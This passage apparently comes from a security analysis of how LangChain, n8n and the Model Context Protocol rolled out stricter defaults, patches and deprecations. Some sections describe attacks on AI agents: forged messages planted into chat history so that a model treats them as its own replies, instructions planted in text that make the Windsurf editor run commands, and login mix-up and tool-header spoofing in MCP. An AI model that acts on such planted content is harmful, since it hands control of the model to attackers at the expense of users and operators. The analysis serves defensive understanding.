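NVD's *CVE-2025-68664* lists fixes in both 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, but OSV's entry lists only 0.3.81. A scanner that relied on OSV's entry alone would mark version 1.2.4 as safe, because 1.2.4 is a higher version number than 0.3.81. Scanners that combine several databases will probably avoid this mistake.

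### Three stricter defaults for load()

Fixing the saving function alone would not have broken anyone's code, but the maintainers also restricted the loading functions in response to findings by two other researchers. The restrictions limit the damage if somebody finds another way to get a fake object into load().

| What load() restricts | New default | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Types of object it will rebuild | allowed_objects="core" | allowed_objects="all", or a list of the types needed |
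| Reading secrets from environment variables | secrets_from_env=False | secrets_from_env=True |
| Templates in the Jinja2 language, which can run Python code | A check that rejects them | init_validator=None |

Each reversal affects only the call that contains it, so a developer can loosen the call that reads the company's own files and keep every other call strict. n8n's server-wide settings don't allow this. But changing a call requires editing the code, so an operator running a finished LangChain application has to wait for its developers, whereas n8n's operators can change their settings themselves.

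LangChain has a partial defence for making these changes in a patch-level release, because it classes load() as a beta function whose behaviour may change. The maintainers had also combined a patch with hardening before, in version 1.0.7. That release fixed a flaw in one template format and hardened two others as a precaution, according to an advisory reproduced by DepScope, which collects known bugs in packages. A Jinja2 template containing {{msg.content}}, which inserts the text of a message, then failed with an error. Inserting message text is ordinary in a chat prompt, so the hardening probably broke some harmless templates.

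### Which types "core" allows

The advisory for CVE-2025-68664 describes the "core" option in two incompatible ways. According to one description, it allows only objects in the langchain_core package. But according to the migration guide, saved ChatOpenAI and ChatAnthropic models, which come from separate integration packages, will load without changes.

LangChain's code supports the narrower description. Supermodel's *_get_default_allowed_class_paths()* reproduces the function that builds the list of allowed types. Under "core", that function goes through LangChain's table of loadable types and skips any whose current location is outside langchain_core. ChatOpenAI is in langchain_openai, so load() rejects it by default. LangChain's current reference page, *load*, also lists partner companies' models only under "all".

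A developer who trusted the migration guide could therefore have upgraded without preparing and found that saved models no longer loaded. The safest fix is to allow ChatOpenAI by name. Setting allowed_objects="all" also removes the error, and is quicker if several types fail, but it allows everything in LangChain's table.

### May 2026: internal code that bypassed the new default

Changing a default doesn't affect code that sets its own value. On 8 May 2026, 136 days after CVE-2025-68664 became public, LangChain disclosed that older parts of its own code could still call load() with allowed_objects="all". OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) reproduces the advisory for this flaw, CVE-2026-44843.

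It names three affected features: RunnableWithMessageHistory, which manages chat histories, and two older ways to follow a running program's progress, astream_log() and version 1 of astream_events(). The December advisory had already listed all three as risky uses, so the maintainers knew then that outside data could reach the loading functions through these features, though they may not have noticed that the features used the broad list.

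An attack worked only if the application accepted structured data from a user, passed it to LangChain without checking its form, and used one of these features. The attacker could then send a block that LangChain rebuilt as a message from the AI. If the application saved that message in the chat history, the model might later treat it as its own reply. The attacker could also create and configure other LangChain objects, some of which might read credentials or contact an outside server. The attacker could not load arbitrary Python objects.

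The maintainers released versions 1.3.3 and 0.3.85 but postponed part of the work:

- **Fixed at once:** a gap in the December patch. A weakness in the check for secrets let some fake objects avoid the marker that should have made them plain data.
- **Deprecated:** the three older features. LangChain's documentation had mostly steered developers towards newer ones, but the maintainers had never formally deprecated the old ones.
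- **Left to future versions:** a rule that developers must state which types load() may rebuild.

The advisory doesn't make clear whether the three features stopped using the broad list in version 1.3.3. It lists that version as fixed but describes the tightening of load() in the future tense.

By December 2026, LangChain had added a narrower option, "messages", which rebuilds only chat messages, but "core" was still the default. LangChain had earlier described the default as safe for simple data such as messages and documents. The current reference page labels it unsafe for data from untrusted sources, although a code example on the same page still calls it "recommended". The stronger warning doesn't help developers who use the default without reading the documentation.

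The deprecation was also easy to miss. In September, four months after the advisory, LangChain's *RunnableWithMessageHistory* page had no visible deprecation notice in its text and linked to two integration guides that used the class. LangChain deprecated the JavaScript version of the class and the matching streaming features in a patch release, 1.1.45.

In February, *LangChain load() is basically eval()* (2026), a post from the security-training company SecDim, had warned that the December fix was too narrow. The post concerns the related flaw in the JavaScript version. It objects that load() interprets data and acts on it in one step, and that the same untrusted data determines which secrets the function looks up. It proposes separate functions to read the text, check it against a policy and build the objects. It acknowledges that it may be too late for such a large redesign, and suggests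 at least renaming the function dangerousLoad().

The May flaw supports the post's main point, because outside data again reached load() by a route the December patch had left open. The comparison with eval(), which runs any text as code, is an exaggeration for the Python version, where load() can build only types that are in LangChain's table or that the developer has added.

Another route became public in July. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2555* (2026) concerns LangSmith, the same company's platform for testing and monitoring agents. LangSmith's functions for downloading shared prompts rebuilt objects from public ones without warning developers that the contents might be untrustworthy.

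### load_prompt: patched, then scheduled for removal

LangChain's older load_prompt() function builds a prompt from a configuration, which may name files to read. It didn't check where those files were. This flaw, CVE-2026-34070, let an attacker who controlled the configuration read certain text, JSON and YAML files that the application could open anywhere on the machine, including files that hold cloud credentials.

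According to DepScope, version 1.2.22 rejects absolute paths and paths that lead out of the current folder. Developers can restore the old behaviour with `allow_dangerous_paths=True`, a name that makes the risk obvious to anyone who later reads the code, as SecDim's suggested name for `load()` would.

The maintainers also deprecated load_prompt() and scheduled its removal for version 2.0.0. Releasebot's *LangChain Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists langchain-core 1.8.4 on 19 November 2026 as the newest version, so the removal hadn't happened by then. A deadline tied to a version number is hard to plan for unless the maintainers also announce its release date.

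The advisory recommended load() and related functions as a replacement because they restrict the types of object they rebuild. Developers who immediately followed this advice had to upgrade again when the maintainers patched those functions in 1.3.3.

### What each approach gained and lost

By waiting for a major version, n8n gave operators notice and a tool for finding problems. It could also patch 1.x without imposing the stricter defaults, as it did in February. But the wait meant that for more than two years, every server kept the old defaults unless its operator changed them.

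The delay also left servers first set up in 2024 and 2025 with the looser defaults. A new installation has no old workflows to break, so n8n could have given only new installations the stricter defaults during 1.x. Shared workflows and tutorials would then have behaved differently on old and new servers, and n8n's support staff would have had more questions to answer. But the change would have protected new users much sooner, and most of them would never have noticed it.

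LangChain's approach was faster and reached more projects. A project that accepted any compatible 1.x version got both the patch and the stricter defaults at its next fresh installation, and the backport brought them to the 0.3 line as well. But developers had no warning period and couldn't install the patch on its own. Because the migration guide was incorrect, even developers who read it carefully could be surprised by the new defaults.

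The case for acting quickly was strongest for the default on secrets. An attacker could use the saving bug to steal keys because environment variables were read automatically, and a developer who needed the old behaviour could restore it with one argument. The case for immediately enforcing the list of allowed types was weaker, because the saving bug already had its own fix and the new list blocked models that many developers use. The maintainers could have logged a warning for those types first and blocked them a few releases later.

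The same company chose that gentler option for LangGraph, its library for long-running agents. According to LangChain's *allowed_msgpack_modules*, LangGraph by default logs a warning about unregistered custom types in saved data and loads them anyway. Developers must opt in to a strict mode that blocks them. The default breaks nothing, but a warning doesn't stop an attack. It would make sense as a step towards blocking, though the setting's documentation gives no date for that.

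### Signs of uptake

Little evidence shows how many users adopted either set of defaults. In *Question about 2.0*, a thread on n8n's forum, one person installed the beta in a separate folder, copied their old workflows into it and found that they all ran unchanged. Another warned that workflows with Python code would need manual work. Both reports fit the listed breaking changes, which don't affect simple workflows but do replace the old way of running Python. But people who try a beta are probably more capable than the average operator, and two comments can't show how often upgrades failed.

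The internet scans described earlier count n8n servers with known flaws, so they don't show how many run version 2.0. A scan for the flaw that affected every version from 1.0.0 up to 2.0 would come close, because the vulnerable servers would be almost exactly those still on 1.x.

Scans can't measure LangChain's uptake in this way, but its maintainers can speed it up by raising the minimum version their integration packages accept. Releasebot records that langchain-openrouter 0.3.0, released in November 2026, requires langchain-core 1.8.3 or later. Anyone who installs that integration also gets the patches and stricter defaults from December and May. Developers who upgrade to use new models will therefore get the hardening too, but an application that nobody maintains will stay on its old version.

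## The Model Context Protocol: retiring features and disputing a default that thousands of projects share

LangChain's maintainers can speed up upgrades through the integration packages they publish, but nobody can do the same for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An AI application contains an MCP client, which connects to MCP servers that offer tools such as a database search. The application and the servers usually have different owners, who upgrade at different times.

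Anthropic created the protocol in late 2024 and gave it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. The maintainers publish dated revisions of a specification, which sets the rules for messages between clients and servers. Developers build clients and servers with software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries of ready-made code. A stricter rule has to go into the specification, then the SDKs, and then the clients and servers.

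Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of clients and 60% of servers support a safer revision. If they pair up at random, only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of connections can use it. A server owner who requires the new revision turns away 40% of clients, so each side has a reason to wait for the other.

The need to keep existing services working can weaken a fix even after everyone has agreed on it. An MCP client may use many login services, and a malicious one can trick it into handing over a code that an honest service issued. The July 2026 revision counters this "mix-up" attack with a field called iss, which identifies the login service. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires clients to check the field if it is present, but only recommends that login services send it. If a service leaves it out, the client carries on without the check. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate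 announcement says a future version will expect clients to reject such responses. Rejecting them immediately would have locked users out of every service that doesn't yet send the field.

### How clients and servers agree on a version

Before July 2026, every connection opened with a handshake where the client and server exchanged protocol versions and capabilities. Each could support several versions, but the Model Context Protocol (2025) required them to agree on one for the whole session. If they had none in common, the client ended the connection.

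In the July revision, every request carries a version number. A server that doesn't support that version returns an error listing the versions it does. The client can then retry with one of those or report the problem to the user, according to the current Model Context Protocol documentation.

Older software doesn't know this method, so developers who want to reach everyone have to support both. The official SDK for the language TypeScript gives client developers three options. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* describes how each works with different servers:

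| Client setting | Old server | New server, default setting | New server that refuses old clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Old protocol | Old protocol | Connection fails |
| Automatic | Old protocol | New protocol | New protocol |
| Fixed to the July revision | Connection fails | New protocol | New protocol |

With the default settings, a client and a server still use the old protocol even when both have upgraded. One practical reason is that in automatic mode the client first sends a test request, which some old servers never answer. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* advises certain command-line tools against automatic mode because their users might have to wait for the request to time out. Some servers built with the official Rust SDK even shut down if they receive anything before the handshake.

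Automatic mode can also get stuck on the old protocol. An application may record that a server is old to avoid repeating the test. If the server's owner later upgrades it, the old handshake still works, so the application gets no sign that its record is out of date. The documentation tells developers to date these records and let them expire.

Falling back to the old protocol keeps the connection working but gives up some of the new rules. For example, the July revision forbids servers from prompting a user unless they are handling a request from that user's client. Earlier revisions only recommended this restriction, so a client that has fallen back can't rely on servers to follow it.

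### The 2026 policy for retiring features

The maintainers used to retire features case by case. They added batching, which combines several messages into one, in March 2025 and removed it in June without a deprecation period. They deprecated an older method of connecting to remote servers without saying when they would remove it. At a meeting in March 2026, large companies that use the protocol complained about supporting old versions forever, which they described as "corrosive tech debt".

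The maintainers responded with SEP-2596. (A SEP is a Specification Enhancement Proposal, the project's formal way of proposing a change.) The resulting Model Context Protocol policy puts every feature in one of three states:

- **Active:** the feature is part of the current specification, and developers should implement it as described.
- **Deprecated:** the feature still works, but new projects shouldn't adopt it and existing ones should move away from it.
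- **Removed:** the feature will be missing from the next revision, though older revisions still describe it.

Deprecating a feature requires a public proposal that gives the reason and explains how to migrate. If the proposal names a replacement, the replacement must be active by the time the deprecation takes effect. This should prevent the problem Microsoft had with its certificate change, when it began warning customers before all of them could comply.

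The feature must then stay deprecated for at least twelve months from the release of the revision that first marks it as deprecated. After that, the Core Maintainers can remove it without another proposal, unless the Lead Maintainers veto the decision. The feature can also stay in place for much longer. In the PHP SDK's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Deprecation policy* wrongly says that removal needs its own proposal, so its readers may expect a second public debate.

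According to the Model Context Protocol proposal, twelve months covers two six-month release cycles, one for SDK maintainers to support the migration and one for everyone else to complete it. The maintainers were reluctant to promise more because the field changes quickly.

The Core Maintainers can shorten the period to 90 days for an active security risk. The feature must have a vulnerability with a published advisory or documented attacks, and the risk must be impossible to reduce while keeping the feature. Going by VulnCheck's timings, even 90 days may be too long for a flaw that attackers exploit.

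The faster route could also take much longer than 90 days, because only a new revision can deprecate or remove a feature. With a revision every six months, a feature found to be flawed just after a release would be deprecated six months later and removed six months after that. The protocol's maintainers could avoid this delay by publishing extra revisions. Ordinary coding errors in an SDK don't need this route, because the SDK's maintainers can patch them at any time.

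Developers are supposed to learn about deprecations from the SDKs. Top-tier SDKs must mark deprecated functions in their code and should warn when a program uses one. For Python, the proposal suggests the standard deprecation warning, which Python hides in many situations.

The proposal acknowledges other gaps. Developers who don't use an official SDK or read the list of changes get no warning, because clients and servers have no message for announcing a deprecation. If an SDK supports only the latest revision, a developer who upgrades rarely could jump from a version before the deprecation to one after the removal. The project also has no shared data on how much people use each feature, so the maintainers can't easily tell how many users a removal would affect.

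### What the registry lists

The project keeps a public list of everything it plans to remove. In August 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* had six entries:

| Feature | Purpose | Replacement | Earliest removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | Tells a server which folders to work in | Tool inputs or server settings | First revision from 28 July 2027 |
| Sampling | Lets a server use the client's language model | A direct connection to a model provider | First revision from 28 July 2027 |
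| Logging | Sends a server's log messages to the client | Ordinary logging tools | First revision from 28 July 2027 |
| Dynamic Client Registration | Registers a client with a login service automatically | A published document describing the client | First revision from 28 July 2027 |
| Two includeContext values | Let a server request extra context when it uses Sampling | Leave the field out | No later than Sampling |
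| HTTP+SSE transport | Connects clients to remote servers | Streamable HTTP | Three months after SEP-2596 became final |

The maintainers hadn't removed anything under the policy by then. They describe the move away from Dynamic Client Registration as part of their security hardening, but they are keeping the old method for login services that don't support the new one.

HTTP+SSE got only three months because the maintainers had already deprecated it in March 2025. If SEP-2596 was final when the July revision came out, the three months ended by late October 2026. But the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement gave the same feature a "year-long offramp." An operator who read only the announcement would expect to have until July 2027, while the registry allows the next revision to drop the feature. Existing connections might still work after that, because SDKs may continue to support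 features removed from the specification.

### The July revision deleted the handshake outright

The maintainers made some much larger changes without any deprecation period. In the July revision, they removed the opening handshake, sessions, the "ping" message for checking a connection, and the ability to resume an interrupted response.

In a session, the server gave the client an identifier to include in every later request. If the server ran on several machines, all of a client's requests had to reach the same machine, or the machines had to share their session records. Without sessions, any machine can handle any request, which makes large services cheaper to run and more reliable. Removing sessions was one of the changes developers had requested most.

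The maintainers published the release candidate on 21 May and the final version on 28 July, which gave developers 68 days to test it. The same revision introduced the twelve-month policy, too late to cover these deletions. Developers therefore got at least a year's notice for logging, which many servers can do without, but about ten weeks' notice for the handshake that opened every connection. The maintainers said such a basic change needed a clean break and that they don't intend to make breaking changes the norm.

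Some developers had to redesign their servers. A shop's server that used the session to remember a customer's basket now has to give the model a basket number, which the model sends back with each later request. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) describes the effect on companies that make advertising software.

But the break was milder in practice than in the specification. Older revisions still exist, and servers built with the TypeScript SDK accept old clients by default. An operator can therefore upgrade a server without cutting off its existing users, as long as the server doesn't depend on sessions.

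SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports an analysis by the internet company Akamai, which found that the revision removes some old security risks, such as unsolicited prompts from servers, but creates new ones. Clients now hold data that a server used to keep, and an attacker might alter that data to hijack a task.

Another risk comes from repeating the requested tool's name in a header, where security filters can easily read it. An attacker could name a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the request itself. The specification calls for servers to reject such mismatches, but this protects only servers whose developers implement the check. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision shifts much of the responsibility for security from the protocol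 to individual developers.

### How many clients and servers have changed

According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), all four top-tier SDKs supported the July revision on the day of its release, and the company began adding support to its own products. The SDKs had nearly half a billion downloads a month. None of this shows how many connections use the new revision, especially since the TypeScript SDK's clients use the old handshake by default.

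There is better evidence on the older change of transport, from HTTP+SSE to Streamable HTTP. With HTTP+SSE, a client keeps one channel open for the server's messages and sends its own to a separate address, while Streamable HTTP needs only one address. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 8,060 servers and 341 clients, and found that 95 of the 341 clients (27.9%) supported Streamable HTTP in August 2025.

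The same study found that SSE was still widespread, but its numbers conflict. The introduction lists 194 clients under SSE and 130 under stdio, a transport for servers on the user's own computer, but the detailed analysis shows that 339 of the 341 clients support stdio. The introduction may count each client only under its main transport.

Guo and colleagues describe the migration as slow, but they date the deprecation of SSE to November 2024. According to the project's registry, SSE was deprecated in March 2025, so developers had had only about five months to migrate. Direct dependents on npm took a median of 164 days to adopt a security fix. By that standard, 28% after five months isn't unusually slow for a change that requires new code.

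Kraishan's census a year later, in August 2026, found SSE in only 308 of the 14,353 registry servers whose code was available to scan. But most registry entries don't list a remote address, and the earliest entry is from September 2025, so the census probably missed many older servers. The scan flagged serious weaknesses in 44.2% of the SSE servers and 12.3% of those using Streamable HTTP. When Kraishan checked a sample of the scanner's findings by hand, only 56% were correct, but those errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

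The most likely explanation is that SSE servers are older and less well maintained. Switching to Streamable HTTP wouldn't fix their other flaws. But if clients stopped supporting SSE, the owners would have to update these servers or lose their users.

Many remote servers also lack a standard login. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and tested 414 of them. Of those 414, 91.8% didn't use OAuth, a standard that lets users give a program limited access to their accounts. Some may have required another kind of key, and others may have offered only public information. Servers that reject strangers are harder to test, so open servers may be overrepresented in the sample. But Padilla cites an earlier scan of 7,973 servers by Zhou and colleagues, who also found that most lacked OAuth.

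Padilla notes that the specification makes OAuth optional. SC Media reports that the July revision makes the newer OAuth 2.1 mandatory, but this probably applies only to servers that require a login. If so, an owner can adopt the revision and still leave a server open to everyone.

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in the third round of measurements, 41.6% were gone 72 hours later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online quickly and without a security review. Many may have been short demonstrations, and some may only have moved to a new address.

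Such rapid turnover makes patch uptake very hard to measure. If a researcher tracked those 464 servers for a flaw, about 271 would be left after three days. The half-life formula used earlier for n8n would then give

3 × 0.693 ÷ ln(464 ÷ 271) ≈ 3.9 days,

even if nobody had installed a fix.

The August census puts unauthenticated exposure much lower, at 9.6% of scanned servers, or 6.8% after correcting for false alarms. Kraishan searched the code for particular signs, such as a disabled login, and included servers that run only on a user's own computer, so the lower figure doesn't mean that owners had secured their servers since July.

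### The dispute over STDIO

With the stdio transport, the client starts the server as a program on its own computer and communicates with it through standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. A developer supplies the command that starts the server, and the SDK runs the command without checking what it does.

This is normal when people write the command for their own computers, but dangerous when an application accepts the command from someone else. For example, a company might run a website for building agents, with a form where customers can add an MCP server. If the site passes the form's contents to the SDK, a customer can enter a command that copies the company's keys.

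In spring 2026 the security company OX Security reported this problem in a series of products. Its paper, *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, describes how the researchers ran commands on six live platforms. In the code editor Windsurf, instructions planted in text could trigger a command without any action by the user. OX Security asked Anthropic to change the official SDKs to run either only commands on an allowlist of permitted commands or only those declared in advance in a manifest file.

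Anthropic declined. According to OX Security, it called the behaviour "expected" and said developers were responsible for checking what they passed to the SDK. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* justifies this view on the grounds that a client that starts a malicious server has already let it run code, so the SDK can't protect the client from it. The policy also says that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox" and that operators who need isolation must provide it themselves.

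That reasoning works for a person who installs a malicious server, but it doesn't fully address the website, where the attacker is a customer who can choose the command, rather than the client or the server.

The best argument for a central change is that so many developers made the same mistake. OX Security made more than 30 separate disclosures. Of the ten affected products it listed, three had a patch (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT), one had only a warning, and six were marked "reported". Tom's Hardware put DocsGPT among the unpatched products, so its status may have changed between the two accounts. If the SDKs had blocked unexpected commands, a project whose maintainers never responded could still have got the protection through an ordinary update.

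The best argument against an allowlist is that it would either block too much or stop too little. Padilla describes npx, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages, and similar Python tools as the main ways to install local servers. Blocking npx in the SDKs would break a large share of legitimate servers, but allowing it would let an attacker use it to run a malicious package. OX Security's own results support this objection. One of the ten products, Upsonic, already had an allowlist, and the researchers got around it by adding arguments to npx and npm commands.

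A manifest would be harder to get around, because the operator would choose the exact commands in advance. It would stop the attack on the website as long as customers couldn't edit the file. But it would break applications that let people add servers while the program is running, including private servers and ones still in development. These applications could write each new command into the manifest automatically, but the flaw would return if those commands came from a web form.

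OX Security says a central change would "instantly" protect every project that uses the SDKs, but the projects would first have to install the new version. As the package records showed, that often takes months. The twelve-month rule wouldn't add to the delay, because SEP-2596 covers the specification, not the functions of individual SDKs.

A more modest change might have prevented many of these mistakes. The SDKs could require developers to confirm in their code that a command comes from a trusted source, much as LangChain requires them to write `allow_dangerous_paths` to restore an unsafe option. Existing programs would need a one-line change. Some developers would add the line without thinking, but the requirement would alert those who hadn't realised that the SDK would run any command.

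It is uncertain how many systems attackers could exploit. OX Security cites more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, but an attacker needs an application that lets outsiders influence the command, and the figures don't show how many applications do.

The dispute hasn't changed the specification. The July revision's list of changes includes no limit on which local programs a client may start. In September, OX Security found security shortcomings after analyzing more than 15,000 MCP servers (Muncaster, 2026, *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*).

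### Servers that change without notice

The owner of a remote server can deliver a fix or a harmful change to all of its users at once. In Kraishan's August census of all 21,643 servers in the public registry, two-fifths of those with more than one version had silently changed their entries while keeping the same identifiers.

The census could compare only descriptions, software packages and network addresses, because none of the registry's 72,606 version records include tool definitions. The changes it found may therefore not be changes to the tools themselves. A server's owner could also change what a tool does without leaving a trace in the registry, so the true amount of silent change could be higher than the census suggests.

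The share is also smaller when measured against the whole registry. Only 8,900 servers had more than one version to compare. About 3,600 of those changed silently, which is 17% of all servers listed, and the 370 that moved to a different host make up 1.7%.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the registry for 89 days and found it fairly stable. About three-quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed their entries, while the most active 5% made 61% of all changes. Within 30 days, 11.9% of servers changed their entry, and only 3.3% changed their description.

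Silent changes seem to be a warning sign. In Kraishan's data, servers with them had about three times the odds of a serious finding in the code scan. The changes probably didn't cause the weaknesses, since a careless developer may both rewrite entries often and write insecure code. The scan found no instructions planted in the servers' tool descriptions, although it could have missed well-hidden ones.

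Kraishan recommends treating a move to a new host as a breaking change that users must approve. Users would rarely be asked. For a person with 20 typical servers, the census figures imply 20 × 0.017 = 0.34 moves over the time those servers had been listed, which was at most 11 months. But requiring approval would delay some security fixes. If an owner moved a server because attackers had taken over the old host, users who hadn't yet approved the move would either lose access or stay connected to the attackers.
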